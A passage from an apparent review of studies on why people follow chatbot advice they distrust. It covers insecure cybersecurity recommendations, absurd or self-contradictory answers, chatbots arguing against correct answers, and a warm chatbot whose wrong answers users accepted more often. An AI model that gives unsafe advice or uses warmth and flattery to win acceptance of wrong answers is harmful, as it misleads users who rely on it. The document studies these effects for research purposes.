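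Other participants made excuses for the chatbot. When it recommended a very long delay before the screen locked, or no lock at all, one participant supposed that "it just tries to maximize the time and forgetting the security". Another said they would never have turned the screen lock off, but their trust in the chatbot rose from 2 to 3 out of 5. This was apparently because it had correctly described where to find the setting, which has little to do with whether its advice was good.

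People resisted the advice more when they knew something that contradicted it. Most distrusted the advice to leave the screen unlocked, because the danger is obvious. Few knew why running two antivirus programs at once causes problems, and the chatbot's argument that one might catch what the other missed sounded sensible.

The set-up also encouraged people to comply. In the story they read, an employer had supplied the chatbot, and the task descriptions told them to act on its advice. One participant wrote, "I trust it because I was told to use it". The study shows that some people will follow advice they doubt, but with fifteen participants, all given these instructions, it can't show how often users do so when nobody has told them to.

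### A poor record followed by sensible advice

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's past performance changes how much its advice persuades people. Participants judged what a person should do in everyday moral dilemmas, using a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds a buyer online who will pay $300.

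In the first of three studies, 189 people in the United Kingdom read advice labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a human with a doctorate in philosophy. They rated the human as more reliable (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100), but the label did not significantly affect how much the advice swayed them. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, also found that people trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but tended to shift their judgements towards the AI's advice.

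In the second study, 490 people gave their view of a dilemma and then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI. It gave half of them useful answers to their questions and the other half absurd ones. For example, it told a participant who asked about lazy teammates that the team should hold daily sessions of interpretive dance and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. Everyone then saw competent advice on the original dilemma and answered it again.

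Participants who saw AdviceAI give absurd answers rated its quality at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 among those who saw the useful version. Even after both groups read the same final advice, the first group rated the adviser 30 points lower and said they were less willing to follow its advice. Yet the study's regression implies that advice to take the selfish option moved both groups about 18 points towards that option. The results are consistent with a slightly weaker effect from the poor adviser, but not a much weaker one.

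In the third study, 663 people used only the good version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish option. Some people read sensible reasons for the recommendation, and others read a neutral restatement of the dilemma instead of reasons. The rest read absurd reasons, for instance that laptops become sentient and might feel unappreciated if sold for only $200.

Advice with sensible reasons persuaded people no more than advice with none. People moved 6.9 points towards the selfish option when the advice gave no reasons, and 6.9 points away from it when the reasons were absurd. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal when they registered the study, so the result needs replicating. They conclude that people judge each piece of advice separately and accept it if it "seems good enough", without weighing its reasons closely or drawing on their memory of the adviser.

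The experiments by Jones and colleagues seem to contradict this, because their participants relied less on a chatbot with a worse record. In the last chat of the third experiment, the chatbot argued against a correct answer that the participant was very confident about. Among participants who had learned the correct answer after each earlier chat, 67% gave in to a chatbot that had always been right, and 21% to one that had always been wrong. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, participants adopted the model's last answer 90% of the time if the model had been right in all four earlier chats, and 55% if it had been right in only two.

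The difference probably comes from the kind of question. Physics questions have correct answers, so a chatbot that has just got four wrong will probably get the fifth wrong too. With a moral dilemma, which has no agreed answer, readers can decide for themselves whether the advice sounds reasonable. AdviceAI's failures were also bizarre, while its last answer looked normal, so participants may have concluded that it was working properly again.

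In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the chatbot's record affected whether participants adopted its answer only when they learned the correct answers. In the second experiment, participants weren't told the correct answers. They still rated errors as more frequent for the chatbot that was always wrong (4.0 out of 7) than for the one that was always right (3.0), but on the last question 89% and 90%, respectively, adopted its answer. Participants were already unsure of that question, so almost everyone switched, which left little room for a difference. But the record also made no significant difference in the third experiment's groups without feedback, where far fewer people switched.

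Seeing a chatbot fail four times in a row is enough to change people's behaviour, but a mild suspicion may not be. In most chatbot use, people get little feedback on whether the answers were right. Someone who asks for financial or dietary advice may not find out for years whether it was wrong, and may then attribute the result to something else.

### Explanations, contradictions and sources

If people judge answers one at a time, the contents of an answer should affect whether they accept it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, using a preregistered experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional model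 called Theta, and half of these answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links to sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but these links led to real and mostly accurate pages, which chatbots don't always provide.

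The figures for wrong answers reflect the difficulty of the questions as well as over-reliance. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so many participants would have picked the wrong answer even without Theta. This also explains why agreement with bare answers was higher when those answers were wrong.

The experiment also shows that ratings can change a lot with little change in behaviour. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, participants rated its justification at 2.8 out of 7. An explanation raised the rating to 5.5, but agreement rose by less than 5 percentage points. Participants mostly agreed with the unexplained answers despite rating their justification poorly, perhaps because they had no better information. One participant wrote, "Without being able to verify info, my gut was my best answer".

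Some of the explanations contradicted their own answers. Theta wrongly answered yes to the question about Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil about 213 million of South America's roughly 430 million people, which is about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83% when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, which occurred in the explanations for three of the twelve questions, and those questions may have differed from the others in some other way. Still, the result resembles that of the moral-advice study, where absurd reasons made people less likely to accept the advice.

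Even so, 70% is a high rate of agreement with self-contradictory answers. The explanations were short, and readers needed no special knowledge to see the contradiction. A contradiction in a long answer about tax law would probably stop fewer people from agreeing with it.

### Why opinion and behaviour come apart

One possible reason is that checking takes effort. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, even though the links were right below the answer. Participants in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* also seldom opened references, but they were still satisfied with the answers.

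Researchers have tested this explanation only in part. Kim and colleagues added links to some answers, which made those answers easier to check, and agreement with wrong answers fell. But links also change how an answer looks, and some participants took missing links as a warning sign. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but opened none. The people who opened a source chose to do so, and may have been more careful in general. A better test would give everyone the same links and make them slower to open for half the participants.

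People may also keep relying on a chatbot they distrust because they lack an alternative. Participants in Lit and colleagues' cybersecurity study had no internet access, and several knew too little about firewalls to work out the settings themselves. The engineering students interviewed by Pal and colleagues trusted teaching assistants more than AI, but found the assistants harder to approach. This explanation is plausible but untested, since neither study compared people who had an alternative with people who didn't. Repeating the cybersecurity experiment and giving half the participants a web browser could test it.

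The idea that people judge each answer on its own has had the most direct tests. Landes and colleagues varied the chatbot's track record and found that it didn't change how persuasive its moral advice was. Jones and colleagues also varied the track record and found a large effect on factual questions, provided that participants learned the correct answers. People therefore seem to judge each answer on its own when they can't tell whether earlier answers were right, or when no answer is clearly right.

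Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's influence may depend on feelings that a warning doesn't change. Their labels lowered trust but didn't change how far people felt that the chatbot understood and cared about them. They also point out that people often accept that flattery can sway others but doubt that it can sway them. No study has tested either idea directly in this setting. The results in *The Decision to Verify* are compatible with the first idea, since people accepted more wrong answers from a warm chatbot but hardly ever mentioned its warmth as a reason.

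### What laboratory tasks leave out

None of these experiments could show whether people stop using a chatbot. Participants had to finish the session to get their payment or course credit, and most of them used a system they would never see again. They could not switch to a competitor, ask a colleague, or come back a week later having forgotten the error. They also had no habit of using the system, whereas someone who has used the same chatbot every day for a year may keep opening it without deciding to.

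A single session also can't show how people respond to repeated errors. In Sen and Lee's study, the chatbot kept its reputation by correcting its own mistake, but they say it is unclear whether this would still work after repeated mistakes. Ryser and colleagues call for studies that follow users over time, because updates to the models could also change people's trust.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people's conversations with an AI for a month. Participants' agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% at the start to 28.5% in the fourth week. The rate at which they questioned it rose from 12.8% at the start to 17.7% in the second week, then fell to 15.6% by the fourth, which was not reliably higher than at the start. Their independent thinking did not improve on the researchers' measure.

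This fits the idea that people rely on an AI system more as they get used to it. But people performed better with the AI's help, so agreeing with it more may have been sensible. The figures are also averages over all conversations, so they don't show what individual participants did after catching the AI in an error.

Surveys of current users are likely to miss people who gave up on chatbots after a false answer. In Pyae's sample, for example, 67% used a chatbot every day. Such surveys will therefore tend to understate how much disapproval reduces reliance.
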